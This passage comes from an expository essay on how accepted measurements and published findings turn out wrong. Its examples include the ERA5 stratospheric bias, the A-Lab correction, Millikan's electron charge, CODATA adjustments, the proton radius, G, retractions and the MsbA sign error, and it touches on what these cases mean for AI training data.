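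The experimenter does not need to know beforehand that the right answer is 60. He starts with the vessel at 50, halfway between the two liquids, and gets 59. He repeats the experiment with the vessel at 59 and gets 59.9, then with the vessel at 59.9 and gets 59.99. Each round removes nine tenths of the remaining error. But if his thermometer always reads 0.4 degrees high, his readings will approach 60.4 just as smoothly.

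Iteration works only if the early standards stay open to correction. If someone had recorded the mercury scale as verified fact in 1772, Regnault's discrepancies would have been taken as evidence that air behaves oddly.

### A weather record with a model inside it

AI forecasting systems learn from a record that somebody has already corrected in this way. Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, both from 2023, trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. ERA5 is a *reanalysis*, which means that it blends observations with a physical model. The model forecasts the next few hours, and software then pulls the forecast towards measurements from balloons, satellites and aircraft. For a single temperature the rule is roughly

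estimate = forecast + K × (measurement − forecast), with K = f² / (f² + m²)

where f and m are the typical errors that the designers assume for the forecast and the measurement. Say that a balloon measures −60 °C and the forecast was −62. If the designers assume equal errors, K is 0.5 and the estimate is −61. If they assume that the forecast's errors are a third the size of the balloon's, K is 0.1 and the estimate is −61.8.

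For part of ERA5, these assumptions were wrong. *Global stratospheric temperature bias and other stratospheric aspects of ERA5 and ERA5.1* (Simmons, Soci and colleagues, 2020) reports that the forecast model ran cold in the lower stratosphere. For the years from 2000 onwards, the Centre used error assumptions derived from a more recent period, when plenty of measurements of how the atmosphere bends navigation satellites' signals were available to correct the model. These measurements became numerous only during 2006. Until then, the balloons had too little influence to correct the model over large areas, so ERA5 is markedly too cold in the lower stratosphere from 2000 to 2006.

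The cold model also caused ERA5 to distort some good data. ERA5 continually estimates the bias of each satellite instrument and subtracts it. Balloon measurements are supposed to anchor these estimates, but in those years the cold model anchored them instead, and Simmons and colleagues found that the procedure overestimated the satellites' warm bias. ERA-Interim, the previous reanalysis, made a similar error after Mount Pinatubo erupted in June 1991. Its model included no volcanic particles, so the procedure treated part of a real warming as a change in the instruments.

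The Centre spotted problems while producing ERA5 but released it before it could fix them fully. It later reran 2000 to 2006 with error assumptions derived from 1979 data and published the result as ERA5.1, which fits the balloon data in the lower stratosphere about as well as ERA-Interim does. The rerun was possible because the original measurements still existed separately from the blend. The difference matters little for forecasting rain, because the two versions are very close in the lower and middle troposphere, where most weather happens. But if a network trains on the original ERA5, its ground truth includes stratospheric temperatures that are too low, and training will penalise it for predicting the correct ones.

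### The A-Lab's X-ray patterns

In the A-Lab, a robot laboratory in Berkeley, software also interpreted the measurements. The robots mix powders, heat them and examine the product by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at characteristic angles, and software compares the resulting pattern of peaks with those of candidate compounds. In November 2023 the team reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had worked for 17 days without human help and produced 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, a success rate of 71%.

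Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the A-Lab's materials was new. They examined 36 compounds that the A-Lab paper classed as full successes, including two that had needed human help, and found errors in the analysis of 35. In 18 cases the fit to the X-ray pattern was very poor, often missing strong peaks. The most common error, in 24 cases, was to report a compound with different metals in a regular order when chemists already knew a version with the same metals arranged at random, and nothing in the data showed the order. For one oxide of tin, antimony and lead, the ordered version and the known disordered one should give almost identical patterns.

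The A-Lab was prone to this error because it relied on the same idealised data to predict its target materials and to recognise whether it had made them. The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystals that represents every compound as perfectly ordered because the standard calculations cannot handle a fraction of an atom. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) explain that they also simulated the targets' X-ray patterns from this database.

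*Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials" more than two years after publication. Szymanski and colleagues now say that "new" meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. The corrected count is 36 compounds out of 57 targets, or 63%, with four more that X-ray diffraction alone cannot settle. They dropped one compound because it had been included in the training data by mistake.

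The claim of dozens of discoveries is gone, and the remaining dispute is about how well the A-Lab makes the materials it targets. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful whether the product is ordered or partly disordered. That standard is fair for a robot that follows recipes, but not for a claim to have discovered an ordered material. They also maintain that for each of the 36, only a fit that includes the target is satisfactory, which is hard to reconcile with the critics' finding that known compounds explain many of the patterns at least as well.

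Nobody in this dispute has challenged the instrument readings. Leeman and colleagues reconstructed the X-ray data from the published graphs and refitted it with the software the A-Lab had used. The disagreement is over which compounds the patterns indicate (the measurement result) and whether they were new (the scientific claim). The copy of the corrected paper in PubMed Central, a public archive, still has a summary line saying that the A-Lab "discovered and synthesized 41 novel compounds", which could mislead anyone who collects facts from the literature.

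### Do the standard replies hold up?

Philosophers who defend observation often point out that the theory behind an instrument need not be the theory under test. Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, argues that this independence can keep a test from being circular. Galileo's telescope relied on assumptions about lenses that do not depend on whether the Earth moves. Ian Hacking argued that if an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope, which work by unrelated physical processes, show the same dots in the same places in a blood platelet, it would be an absurd coincidence for the dots to be artifacts of both instruments. Allan Franklin listed the checks by which experimenters come to trust an apparatus, such as confirming that a new spectrometer reproduces the known lines of hydrogen before using it on anything else.

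This is the strongest of the replies, and it also explains how the two AI cases went wrong. ERA5 improved once it had measurements that did not depend on the cold model. The A-Lab lacked that independence because one database supplied both the targets and the patterns for recognising them. Independence is not always available, as De Luc found, but a test can do without it. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley designed their experiment on the assumption that light travels through an ether, and the results counted against the ether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that what matters is whether the assumptions guarantee the outcome. The A-Lab's assumptions did not guarantee success, since 17 targets failed, but they gave it very little chance of noticing when an apparent success was a known compound in a disordered form.

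In the 1980s, Jerry Fodor replied that perception is largely unaffected by belief, so people with rival theories can see the same thing. He inferred this from the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. He may be right about lines on paper, but people's reports of what they see can still be biased. In the 1920s, assistants in Hans Pettersson's laboratory in Vienna counted faint flashes on a screen as evidence that certain elements were disintegrating. James Chadwick, visiting from a rival laboratory, secretly altered the equipment so that no particles could reach the screen, and the assistants still reported flashes at nearly the same rate. An automatic counter would have removed this problem, but scientists would still have had to get from its readings to a result, and Fodor's argument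 doesn't address that step.

Jim Bogen and Jim Woodward (1988) distinguished *data* from *phenomena*. A phenomenon is something stable that a theory can predict, such as lead melting at about 327.5 °C. The individual thermometer readings behind that figure are data, and no theory of lead predicts them, because they also depend on the apparatus, the purity of the sample and many chance factors. When Bernard Katz recorded the electrical activity of nerves, his data included signals caused by the footsteps of his teacher, A. V. Hill, on the stairs. This useful distinction is close to the one between readings and results, and it shows that data can be free of the theory under test. But somebody still has to decide which signals came from the nerve and which came from the footsteps. Robert Millikan, measuring the charge of the electron in 1912, wrote "Publish" beside the data for one oil drop.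 After calculating a value that did not fit the others, he wrote "Won't work" and left the drop out without explaining why.

### Fallible, but not arbitrary

Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier could agree on a reading while disagreeing about what it measured, which suggests that theory does not dictate readings. Priestley believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, and he taught Lavoisier to test how much of it a gas contains by reading the water level in a tube. Lavoisier later concluded that the test measured oxygen, which Priestley did not believe in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lavoisier went on reporting the same water levels. This example also answers Schlick's fairy tale better than Hempel did, because an experimenter, unlike someone writing a fairy tale, cannot choose the water level.

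Mariam Thalos goes further, arguing that certifying a quantity by measurement is, in an important sense, prior to theorizing. Regnault's work fits this view fairly well. He showed that air thermometers give one stable quantity before physicists had a settled theory of what heat was. But he had not shown that the quantity rises evenly with temperature, and physicists needed later theory to correct his scale.

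Duhem's point that a failed prediction can be blamed on any assumption may still seem to make the choice arbitrary. Probability theory shows why it usually isn't. Suppose that the father with the thermometer gives his daughter the medicine. He thinks there is a 60% chance that it will lower her temperature within the hour, and he is 95% sure that the thermometer works. If it is broken, it is stuck at 38.4. An hour later it still displays 38.4. Logic allows him to blame either the medicine or the thermometer, but the two are not equally likely to be at fault:

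- medicine failed, thermometer works: 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38
- medicine worked, thermometer stuck: 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03
- medicine failed, thermometer stuck: 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02

These add up to 0.43. The probability that the medicine worked drops from 60% to 0.03/0.43, or about 7%, while the probability that the thermometer works drops only from 95% to 88%. So he should mostly blame the medicine, but also trust the thermometer a little less. If he then tries a second thermometer and it shows 37.2, he can change his mind.

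If he had recorded "the thermometer works" as a verified fact, the unchanged display would have permanently reduced the probability that the medicine worked to exactly zero.

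## How often do accepted measured values turn out wrong?

In 1917 the physicist Robert Millikan published a value for the charge of the electron that was 0.6% too low, and for about 15 years nobody suspected the error. He had timed tiny oil drops as they moved through the air between two metal plates, with the voltage on and off. To calculate the charge from those times, he needed the viscosity of air, which determines how much the air slows a drop. NIST's *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts* traces most of the error to his viscosity value, which came almost entirely from one of his students, who had made a subtle mistake in measuring it.

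Physicists discovered the error in Millikan's value for the charge e in the 1930s, using a method that did not involve air. They calculated e as F/N, where F is the electric charge needed to deposit one mole of a metal such as silver from a solution, and N is the number of atoms in a mole, which they worked out from the spacing of atoms in crystals, using X-rays. This gave 4.8021 ± 0.0009, in units of 10⁻¹⁰ esu, against Millikan's 4.774 ± 0.002. When they recalculated Millikan's result with a better value for the viscosity of air, the two methods agreed. His instrument readings had been good enough, and the error was in the result he calculated from them.

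Accounts differ on how large Millikan's error was relative to his stated uncertainty. NIST gives that uncertainty as ±0.002, which puts the modern value about 15 uncertainties from his. Other accounts put it three standard deviations away, which implies that his stated uncertainty was much larger.

### Did later values creep up?

In Richard Feynman's well-known account, each new value after Millikan's came out a little higher than the last, because physicists looked for a reason to reject a number far above Millikan's but did not look so hard when their number was close to his.

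SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) checks Feynman's story of a slow climb against 17 published values from 1913 to 1951, and the climb is hard to see in them. In units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, Millikan's value is 1.592 and the modern one is 1.6022. The list has nothing between 1917 and 1928. X-ray measurements then gave 1.5924 in 1928, 1.5988 in 1929 and 1.6031 by 1931, the last of which was too high. Two values from 1936 that depended on the viscosity of air were 1.6071 and 1.5850, one above the modern value and one below. The list includes only the papers its compiler could find, so Feynman may have been right about some of the people involved. The 1928 result looks suspicious because it nearly matched Millikan's value despite using a different method, and it was wrong by about four times its stated uncertainty.

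The history of measurements of the speed of light, which Bokulich and Bocchi recount in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, provides better evidence of this kind of bias. Raymond Birge, a Berkeley physicist who compiled recommended values of the constants, gave the speed of light as 299,796 ± 4 km/s in 1929. In 1941 he replaced this with 299,776 ± 4 km/s, based on eight results from six investigators using four different methods. The modern value is 299,792.458 km/s, so Birge had replaced a value that was right to within its stated error with one that was wrong by about four times its stated error. Some physicists had suggested that the speed of light was changing.

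Birge later wrote that one would hardly expect so many systematic errors to go in the same direction. His colleague Ernest Lawrence's explanation was that an experimenter with a new apparatus at first gets numbers far from the accepted value, looks for faults, and stops looking when the result comes close to what everyone expects. Physicists call this the *bandwagon effect*. It weakens the argument from independent methods, because experimenters with unrelated instruments may still all know which answer is expected. Many laboratories now guard against it with blinding, which hides part of the calculation, such as a correction to one of the inputs, until the analysis is finished.

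### Forty-one thousand measurements

*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002; first published in 1986) compared older published values with later, more accurate ones. If physicists state their uncertainties correctly, the later value should fall outside the earlier one's 98% interval about 2% of the time. For 306 estimates of particle properties, this happened 7% of the time. In seven other sets, each with 14 to 40 estimates, the rate ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. In one case, six measurements of a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter made before 1973 agreed reasonably well with each other, but later ones differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. Nobody had found a reason for the discrepancy in the experiments.

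Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, took a much larger sample of about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Each quantity had at least five measurements with clearly stated uncertainties. Bailey compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity by calculating

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two values and u₁ and u₂ their standard uncertainties. If one thermometer gives 38.2 ± 0.3 °C and another gives 37.2 ± 0.4 °C for the same child, the difference is 1.0, the combined uncertainty is 0.5, and z is 2.

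If errors follow the normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) and the stated uncertainties are right, z should exceed 5 in about 6 pairs out of 10 million. These are the "five-sigma" disagreements. Bailey found far more of them:

| Data | z above 2 | z above 5 | z above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories measuring the same sample | 35% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
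| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Normal curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% | practically 0 |

Five-sigma disagreements were about 35,000 times more common in medicine than the normal curve predicts, and about 200,000 times more common between laboratories measuring the same sample. These rates are for pairs of measurements, so they overstate the share of bad measurements. If one value in ten is badly off, it affects 9 of the 45 pairs, or 20%. Halving the rates to account for this still leaves them about 17,500 and 100,000 times higher than the normal curve predicts.

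The share of disagreements also falls slowly as z increases. In nuclear physics, it drops only by a factor of about four between z = 5 and z = 10. Under a normal distribution, it would drop by a factor of more than 10¹⁶. Bailey's explanation is that scientists usually find the errors that make their results inconsistent, but few of their consistency checks are truly independent, so some large errors get through. At NIST, a ring that positioned samples slipped slowly over 35 years and distorted measurements of several radioactive half-lives. At CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, stray currents from local trains disturbed the magnets of an accelerator.

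The worst agreement is between laboratories measuring the same sample. These laboratories don't know the expected answer or each other's results, so neither can influence what they report. Some of their disagreements are blunders, such as a report of 139,352 ± 0.82 units of radioactivity in water that contained about 31. Bailey thinks physics measurements would probably agree less well too without the influence of expectations. He found that they agree better when published close together in time, as the bandwagon effect would predict.

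Great care helps. For physical standards such as mass and length, Bailey estimates that six leading national laboratories would disagree by more than five sigma only about 0.1% of the time. That is still over a thousand times the rate expected from a normal distribution, and the same laboratories did much worse when they measured things like the mercury in salmon.

### How committees combine conflicting values

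Scientists usually take the value of a physical constant from CODATA, the Committee on Data of the International Science Council, rather than from a single measurement. CODATA publishes a new set of recommended values every four years. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (Mohr, Newell and colleagues, 2024) describes how the committee arrived at the 2022 values.

For one quantity measured several times, the method is a weighted average, in which each value has a weight of 1/u². A measurement with half the uncertainty therefore counts four times as much. But most constants depend on one another. Millikan's charge, for instance, is linked to F and N, so a new measurement of any of the three affects the others. CODATA therefore adjusts the constants together. It looks for the set of values that minimizes

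χ² = Σ ((measured value − value the constants predict) / u)²

The predictions come from physical theory. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2012), which describes the 2010 adjustment, states that the committee assumes this theory is valid. But theorists can make mistakes when they calculate the predictions. Bailey mentions that the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism, moved by 6.5 standard uncertainties between the 2006 and 2010 adjustments because of such a mistake.

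In 2022 the committee had 133 input data and 79 constants to adjust, which left 54 degrees of freedom. If the stated uncertainties were right, χ² should have been around 54. It was 109.6, which would happen by chance about once in 100,000 adjustments. Eight of the inputs accounted for about 70% of that total. The committee multiplied the uncertainties of one large group of data by 1.7 and those of a smaller group by 2.5, which reduced χ² to 44.2.

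The Particle Data Group, an international team that compiles the properties of subatomic particles, does something similar with what it calls a scale factor. Suppose that three experiments measure a particle's lifetime and get 10, 10 and 13, each with an uncertainty of 1 (the figures are invented). Then

average = 11, with uncertainty 1/√3 = 0.58

χ² = (10 − 11)² + (10 − 11)² + (13 − 11)² = 6

S = √(χ² / (N − 1)) = √(6/2) = 1.73

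where N is the number of measurements. Because S is greater than 1, the group multiplies the uncertainty of the average by it, and the published value becomes 11 ± 1.0 instead of 11 ± 0.58. The average itself does not move. If the third experiment was the only good one and the lifetime is really 13, the published value is still wrong by two uncertainties, though this is better than the three and a half it would have been without scaling.

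A scale factor increases the stated uncertainty only when measurements disagree. It would not have helped with the speed of light in 1941, when eight measurements agreed on the wrong value, or with Millikan's value for the electron's charge while there was no other measurement to compare it with.

The committees could publish wider uncertainties from the start. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2019) describes a dilemma between safety and precision. Wide uncertainties make a value less likely to need an embarrassing revision, but they also hide the conflicts that help scientists find errors. Bokulich and Bocchi report that E. Richard Cohen and Jesse DuMond, who took over Birge's work, preferred precision for this reason. They thought the main purpose of re-evaluating the constants was to find discrepancies, and did not expect to arrive at the "true" values. In 1971 their successor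 Barry Taylor proposed that every table of constants carry a warning label "in large bright red letters", since a significant change in one constant generally shifts others too.

### The proton that shrank

The radius of the proton is the best recent example of an accepted value that failed. In the 2014 adjustment it was 0.8751 ± 0.0061 femtometres (a femtometre is a millionth of a billionth of a metre). In 2018 it was 0.8414 ± 0.0019. The shift, in units of the old uncertainty, is

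(0.8751 − 0.8414) / 0.0061 = 5.5

On the normal curve, an error this large should occur less than once in 20 million times.

Physicists can work out the proton's radius from the frequencies of laser light that make a hydrogen atom jump between energy levels. The atom's electron spends a tiny fraction of its time inside the proton, which slightly shifts some of these levels. Physicists use quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, to calculate the radius from the measured frequencies. In 2010 Randolf Pohl and colleagues published a measurement that replaced the electron with a muon, a similar particle about 200 times heavier. A muon orbits about 200 times closer, so it is several million times more likely to be inside the proton, which makes the effect of the proton's size much easier to detect. *The Proton Radius Puzzle and Discrepancies in Proton Structure Measurements*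 (2025) gives their result as 0.84184 ± 0.00067 femtometres.

The better value had been in print for four years when CODATA's 2014 adjustment closed. The committee left the muonic result out because it disagreed so badly with measurements of ordinary hydrogen and with experiments that scatter electrons off protons. That was defensible at the time, because one new technique contradicted decades of work and its calculation needs more than 20 theoretical corrections, any of which might have been wrong. But anyone who treated the 2014 value as certain would have had to reject the muonic measurement or change the physics. Many physicists did explore new physics. According to *The Proton Radius Puzzle* (2026), the discrepancy was exciting because it pointed to a breakdown of Coulomb's law, the basic law of electric force.

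The 2018 adjustment included the muonic data, but the disagreement remained. When Mohr and colleagues reran the 2022 adjustment without the muonic data, they got a radius of 0.8529 from ordinary hydrogen and its heavier form, deuterium, which was 2.8 standard deviations above the muonic value of 0.8406. They wrote that the puzzle was "not yet over". They also dropped the electron-scattering results, because experts could not agree on how to analyse them and different methods gave significantly different radii from the same data.

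New measurements of ordinary hydrogen have since settled the dispute in favour of the smaller radius. *Precision spectroscopy of the 2S-nP transitions in atomic hydrogen* (2025) reported a value that agreed with the muon measurements and differed from the older hydrogen data by 3.3 standard deviations. The same group then measured a different transition and kept the result blinded during the analysis. *Sub-part-per-trillion test of the Standard Model with atomic hydrogen* (Maisenbacher, Wirthl and colleagues, 2026) reports a radius of 0.8406 femtometres, which rules out the old, larger radius at more than five standard deviations. Physics World reports that a second group working with hydrogen also found the smaller radius, and *The Proton Radius Puzzle* concludes that the puzzle "is no more". However, the new measurements do not by themselves explain what was wrong with the old ones.

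### The gravitational constant

Physicists still disagree about the strength of gravity, usually written G, after more than 225 years of measurement. The gravitational force between objects small enough to fit in a laboratory is tiny, and nothing can shield them from the gravity of everything else nearby. G also has no known link to the other constants, so physicists cannot use those constants to check it, as they did with Millikan's value for the electron's charge.

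CODATA uses 16 measurements of the gravitational constant G, published between 1982 and 2019. In units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², they range from 6.6719 to 6.6756, a spread of about 0.055%, although the most precise ones have stated uncertainties of only 0.0012%. A Chinese group published two of these most precise values in 2018, using different methods, and they differ by 0.0045%. To make the 16 results compatible, the committee multiplied all of their uncertainties by 3.9, because its rules require every result to lie within two enlarged uncertainties of the recommended value. Before the enlargement, the furthest was 7.75 uncertainties away. The recommended value is 6.67430 ± 0.00015.

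The most discrepant measurements of the gravitational constant came from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris, which had built two versions of a torsion balance. In this device, weights hang from a thin metal strip, which twists when other weights nearby attract them. The BIPM's results from 2001 and 2013 agreed with each other but were higher than almost everyone else's, so in 2016 the BIPM shipped the second balance to NIST. Another team repeated the experiment there, blinded, as *Measurement of Newton's gravitational constant with the BIPM torsion balance* explains. The work took a decade. *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant using the BIPM Torsion Balance* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports that during this time the team found that gas pressure had been disturbing its earlier measurements.

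*Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, April 2026) reports a value for G of 6.67387 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². The BIPM's 2013 result, from essentially the same apparatus, was 6.67554 ± 0.00016 in the same units, so the two differ by about ten times the BIPM's stated uncertainty. The NIST team got nearly the same value with copper weights as with sapphire ones, so the material doesn't seem to be the cause. Their value is also lower than CODATA's by about three times CODATA's uncertainty, which had already been enlarged. The BIPM's 2001 and 2013 results agree with each other and could be reported as a successful replication, but both now appear to be wrong.

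In an older and more extreme case, Germany's national metrology institute reported a value of G in 1996 that differed from the accepted one by 50 standard deviations. According to Bailey, it took eight years to find the cause, a plausible but false assumption about part of the apparatus that applied an electric force. Nobody has shown that any of these disagreements requires a new theory of gravity. Physicists are still looking for ordinary causes, and *Atmospheric Newtonian noise in torsion-balance measurements of the gravitational constant G* (2026) considers one candidate, the gravitational pull of the surrounding air.

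### Constants that nobody can revise

Some entries in CODATA's tables have no uncertainty. The speed of light has been exactly 299,792,458 m/s since 1983, when an international agreement defined the metre as the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. On 20 May 2019, a reform of the International System of Units (SI) fixed the values of four more constants, including Planck's constant h and the electron's charge. The charge, which Millikan had measured, is now exactly 1.602176634 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs.

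No future experiment can show that these numbers are wrong, because they define the units. If someone sends light down a tube and gets a speed of 299,800 km/s, the tube must be shorter than they thought or their clock must be off. Measuring the electron's charge with oil drops would likewise only test the equipment.

The reform did not get rid of the uncertainty, but moved it to other quantities. Until 2019, a kilogram was by definition the mass of a particular metal cylinder kept near Paris. The cylinder's mass was therefore exact, while Planck's constant had to be measured. Now Planck's constant is exact and the cylinder's mass has to be measured, initially with an uncertainty of about 10 micrograms. The magnetic constant μ₀, which relates electric currents to the magnetic fields they produce, used to be exact as well. It satisfies

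μ₀ = 2hα / (e²c)

where α is the fine-structure constant. With h, e and the speed of light c all fixed, the whole uncertainty in α passes to μ₀.

Fixed constants could go into the verified tier, as theorems could, with no risk that a later measurement would contradict them. This is only because their values are definitions. They still need a date, because an older table will give h a slightly different value with an uncertainty, and both tables were correct when they were published. The exact speed of light in metres per second tells a model how the metre is defined, but the model still has to rely on measurements for the length of any object.

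### How much do the errors matter?

Most of these errors are small for practical purposes. Millikan's value was off by 0.6%, Birge's speed of light by about 0.005%, and the proton's radius by about 4%, which is unusually large for a constant. Some revisions are large relative to the stated uncertainty but tiny in absolute terms. The Rydberg constant, which sets the scale of hydrogen's energy levels, changed by more than five times its old uncertainty between 2014 and 2018 because its value is tied to the proton's radius, but that was a change of only about three parts in 100 billion. The difference would not affect an engineer's or a doctor's work, or a language model's answer to almost any question they might ask.

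Values also tend to converge as methods improve. In Bailey's data, the uncertainties of nuclear and particle measurements halved about every 15 years, and those of fundamental constants fell twice as fast. Thomas Kuhn, whose work led many philosophers to doubt that science progresses steadily, said he knew of no change of theory that had reduced quantitative accuracy. The Particle Data Group describes the history of its values as mostly "a dull progression toward greater precision".

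*Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) disputes the word "dull", because six of the quantities in the group's historical graphs moved outside their original error bars. It also points out that these bars show one standard deviation, so many values should fall outside them (about a third, if the uncertainties are stated correctly). On this evidence, particle physicists have a better record than the famous cases suggest. Bailey likewise found that researchers in most fields judge the typical size of their errors fairly well, but underestimate the rare large ones.

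This suggests that measurement results would be safer to use if stated with much wider margins. If errors were normally distributed, 95% of pairs of measurements would agree to within about two combined uncertainties. In Bailey's data, reaching 95% took 3.5 combined uncertainties in medicine, 4.0 in nuclear physics, 7.2 for fundamental constants and 9.0 between laboratories measuring the same sample. Wider margins reduce the failures but do not eliminate them, since a few pairs disagree by more than ten combined uncertainties.

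Very wide margins make a result nearly certain to be right. If Millikan had written in 1917 only that the electron's charge was between 1.5 and 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, he would still be right today. But the X-ray value of the 1930s also falls inside that range, so nobody would have noticed a conflict or looked for the error in the viscosity of air he had used.

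## How much published research is retracted or fails to replicate?

Dozens of teams have measured the speed of light, but many published findings rest on a single study. A *retraction* is a journal's notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. In a *reproduction*, researchers run the same analysis on the same data to check whether they get the published numbers. In a *replication*, they test the same claim on data the original study did not use. If a trial tested a fever medicine on children, recalculating its results from the recorded temperatures would be a reproduction, and giving the medicine to other children would be a replication.

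### Counting retractions

Journals retract very few papers. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 2 to 8 retractions per 10,000 papers, and a rate above 20 per 10,000 for 2022. Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions, had more than 55,000 in its database in February 2025, according to its column *Weekend reads* (2025).

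Retractions peaked in 2023 at more than 10,000. Most came from one publisher, Hindawi, which was removing papers accepted through compromised peer review. Enago, a company that sells editing services to researchers, counts 11,030 more for 2024 and 2025 combined. That is about 5,500 a year, roughly half the 2023 figure, though Enago presents it as continued growth. Yearly totals fluctuate because journals often retract in batches after an investigation. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports that the journal *Bioengineered* retracted the 119 papers in October 2026 amid investigations into suspected paper mills, businesses that sell ready-made and often fabricated papers.

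Retractions also come late. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,330 retracted clinical trials. The median time from publication to retraction was 21 months, and a quarter of the trials took more than seven years to be retracted.

Estimates of how many retractions are due to misconduct depend on how thoroughly researchers investigated the causes. *Retractions in the research literature* (2006) covered 395 papers retracted between 1982 and 2002, and attributed 27% to misconduct and 62% to unintentional error. In 2012, Ferric Fang and colleagues examined 2,047 retracted biomedical papers and attributed 67% to misconduct (including plagiarism and publishing the same paper twice) and 21% to error. They also consulted outside sources, such as official misconduct findings, which showed that some retraction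 notices had concealed fraud. The notices are still a poor guide to causes. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), a post on a publisher's blog, says they vary considerably in detail and terminology. Xu and colleagues found that 71% of the trials they examined had a problem with the data, a category that includes both fraud and honest mistakes.

The retraction rate differs from the error rate, partly because some retracted papers may have correct findings. Oransky and Allen (2026), in *Nothing but the Truth*, mention researchers who peer-review their own manuscripts, which deceives the journal but does not change the data. False papers that are never retracted create a larger discrepancy, because a false paper stays in print unless somebody tests it, complains and persuades the journal to act. *Beyond retractions*, a commentary on Xu and colleagues' study, calls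 retractions "only the tip of a much larger iceberg". A field may have no retractions because it has no errors or because nobody is looking for them.

### A sign error and five retractions

In 2006 and 2007 the crystallographer Geoffrey Chang and colleagues retracted five papers on the structures of two bacterial proteins, MsbA and EmrE. The cause was a mistake in a computer program, and as far as anyone knows, the X-ray readings were sound.

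A protein crystal scatters X-rays into thousands of spots, and a detector records how bright each one is. The spots come in pairs, labelled (h, k, l) and (−h, −k, −l). The two would be equally bright except for a slight effect of heavy atoms, which Chang's group had soaked into the crystals for this purpose. The quantity that matters is the difference

Δ = |F(h, k, l)| − |F(−h, −k, −l)|

where |F| is, after corrections, the square root of a spot's brightness. Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, explains that a program written in Chang's laboratory swapped the two members of each pair. Every Δ therefore kept its size but changed its sign, and the rest of the calculation produced a mirror image of the protein.

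Helices in natural proteins nearly always twist to the right, so a sharp image would have revealed the mistake by showing them twisting to the left. But the data for the first MsbA structure were too coarse to show this clearly. Chang and his colleagues fitted a molecule of normal handedness into the mirror-image map, which put essentially every atom in the wrong place.

The usual quality checks could not detect the swap. Jeffrey took good data from two other proteins, deliberately reversed the sign of Δ, and ran standard software on both versions. The quality scores were almost the same. Crystallographers leave some spots out when they fit a structure, then test how well the structure predicts them. The MsbA model did badly on this test, which was the one warning sign in the original work. Chang's group attributed the poor fit to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the molecule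 at once, which brought the score down to a publishable level.

Work by other laboratories exposed the errors in 2006. By then the false structures had led other scientists to distrust good data. Gregory Petsko, quoted in Third Bit's *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted* (2007), wrote that a number of researchers had been unable to publish results that seemed to contradict Chang's structures. He knew of at least one whose grant application had been rejected for the same reason.

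Chang's group published corrected structures in late 2007. PDBj's *Crystal Structure of Eschericia coli MsbA*, the archive entry for one of them, dates the X-ray data to 1 February 2001, months before the first wrong structure appeared, so the group probably reinterpreted its old data correctly. A training set that stored only the brightness of the X-ray spots as fact would have needed no correction in 2006, while one that stored the positions of the atoms would have had nearly all of them wrong.

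### How the Protein Data Bank marks a withdrawn structure

Chang's structures were in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of protein structures determined by experiment. Google DeepMind used this archive as ground truth to train AlphaFold, its system for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence.

The archive never deletes a structure it has released, and old files remain available for download, according to wwPDB (2025), the organisation that runs it. If the depositors correct the positions of the atoms, the entry keeps its identifier and gets a new version. If the experimental data change, the depositors must make a new entry. They can have the old one marked "obsolete", and website searches for it then lead to the replacement. If a journal retracts the paper because the structure is unsound, the archive marks the entry obsolete without a replacement, states the reason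 and cites the retraction notice.

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) removed Chang's first structure from its current entries on 21 November 2006, according to RCSB PDB's *STRUCTURE OF MSBA FROM ESCHERICHIA COLI* (2001). *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* reports that AlphaFold was trained on a copy of the PDB from 28 August 2019, so the training data presumably did not include Chang's withdrawn structures.

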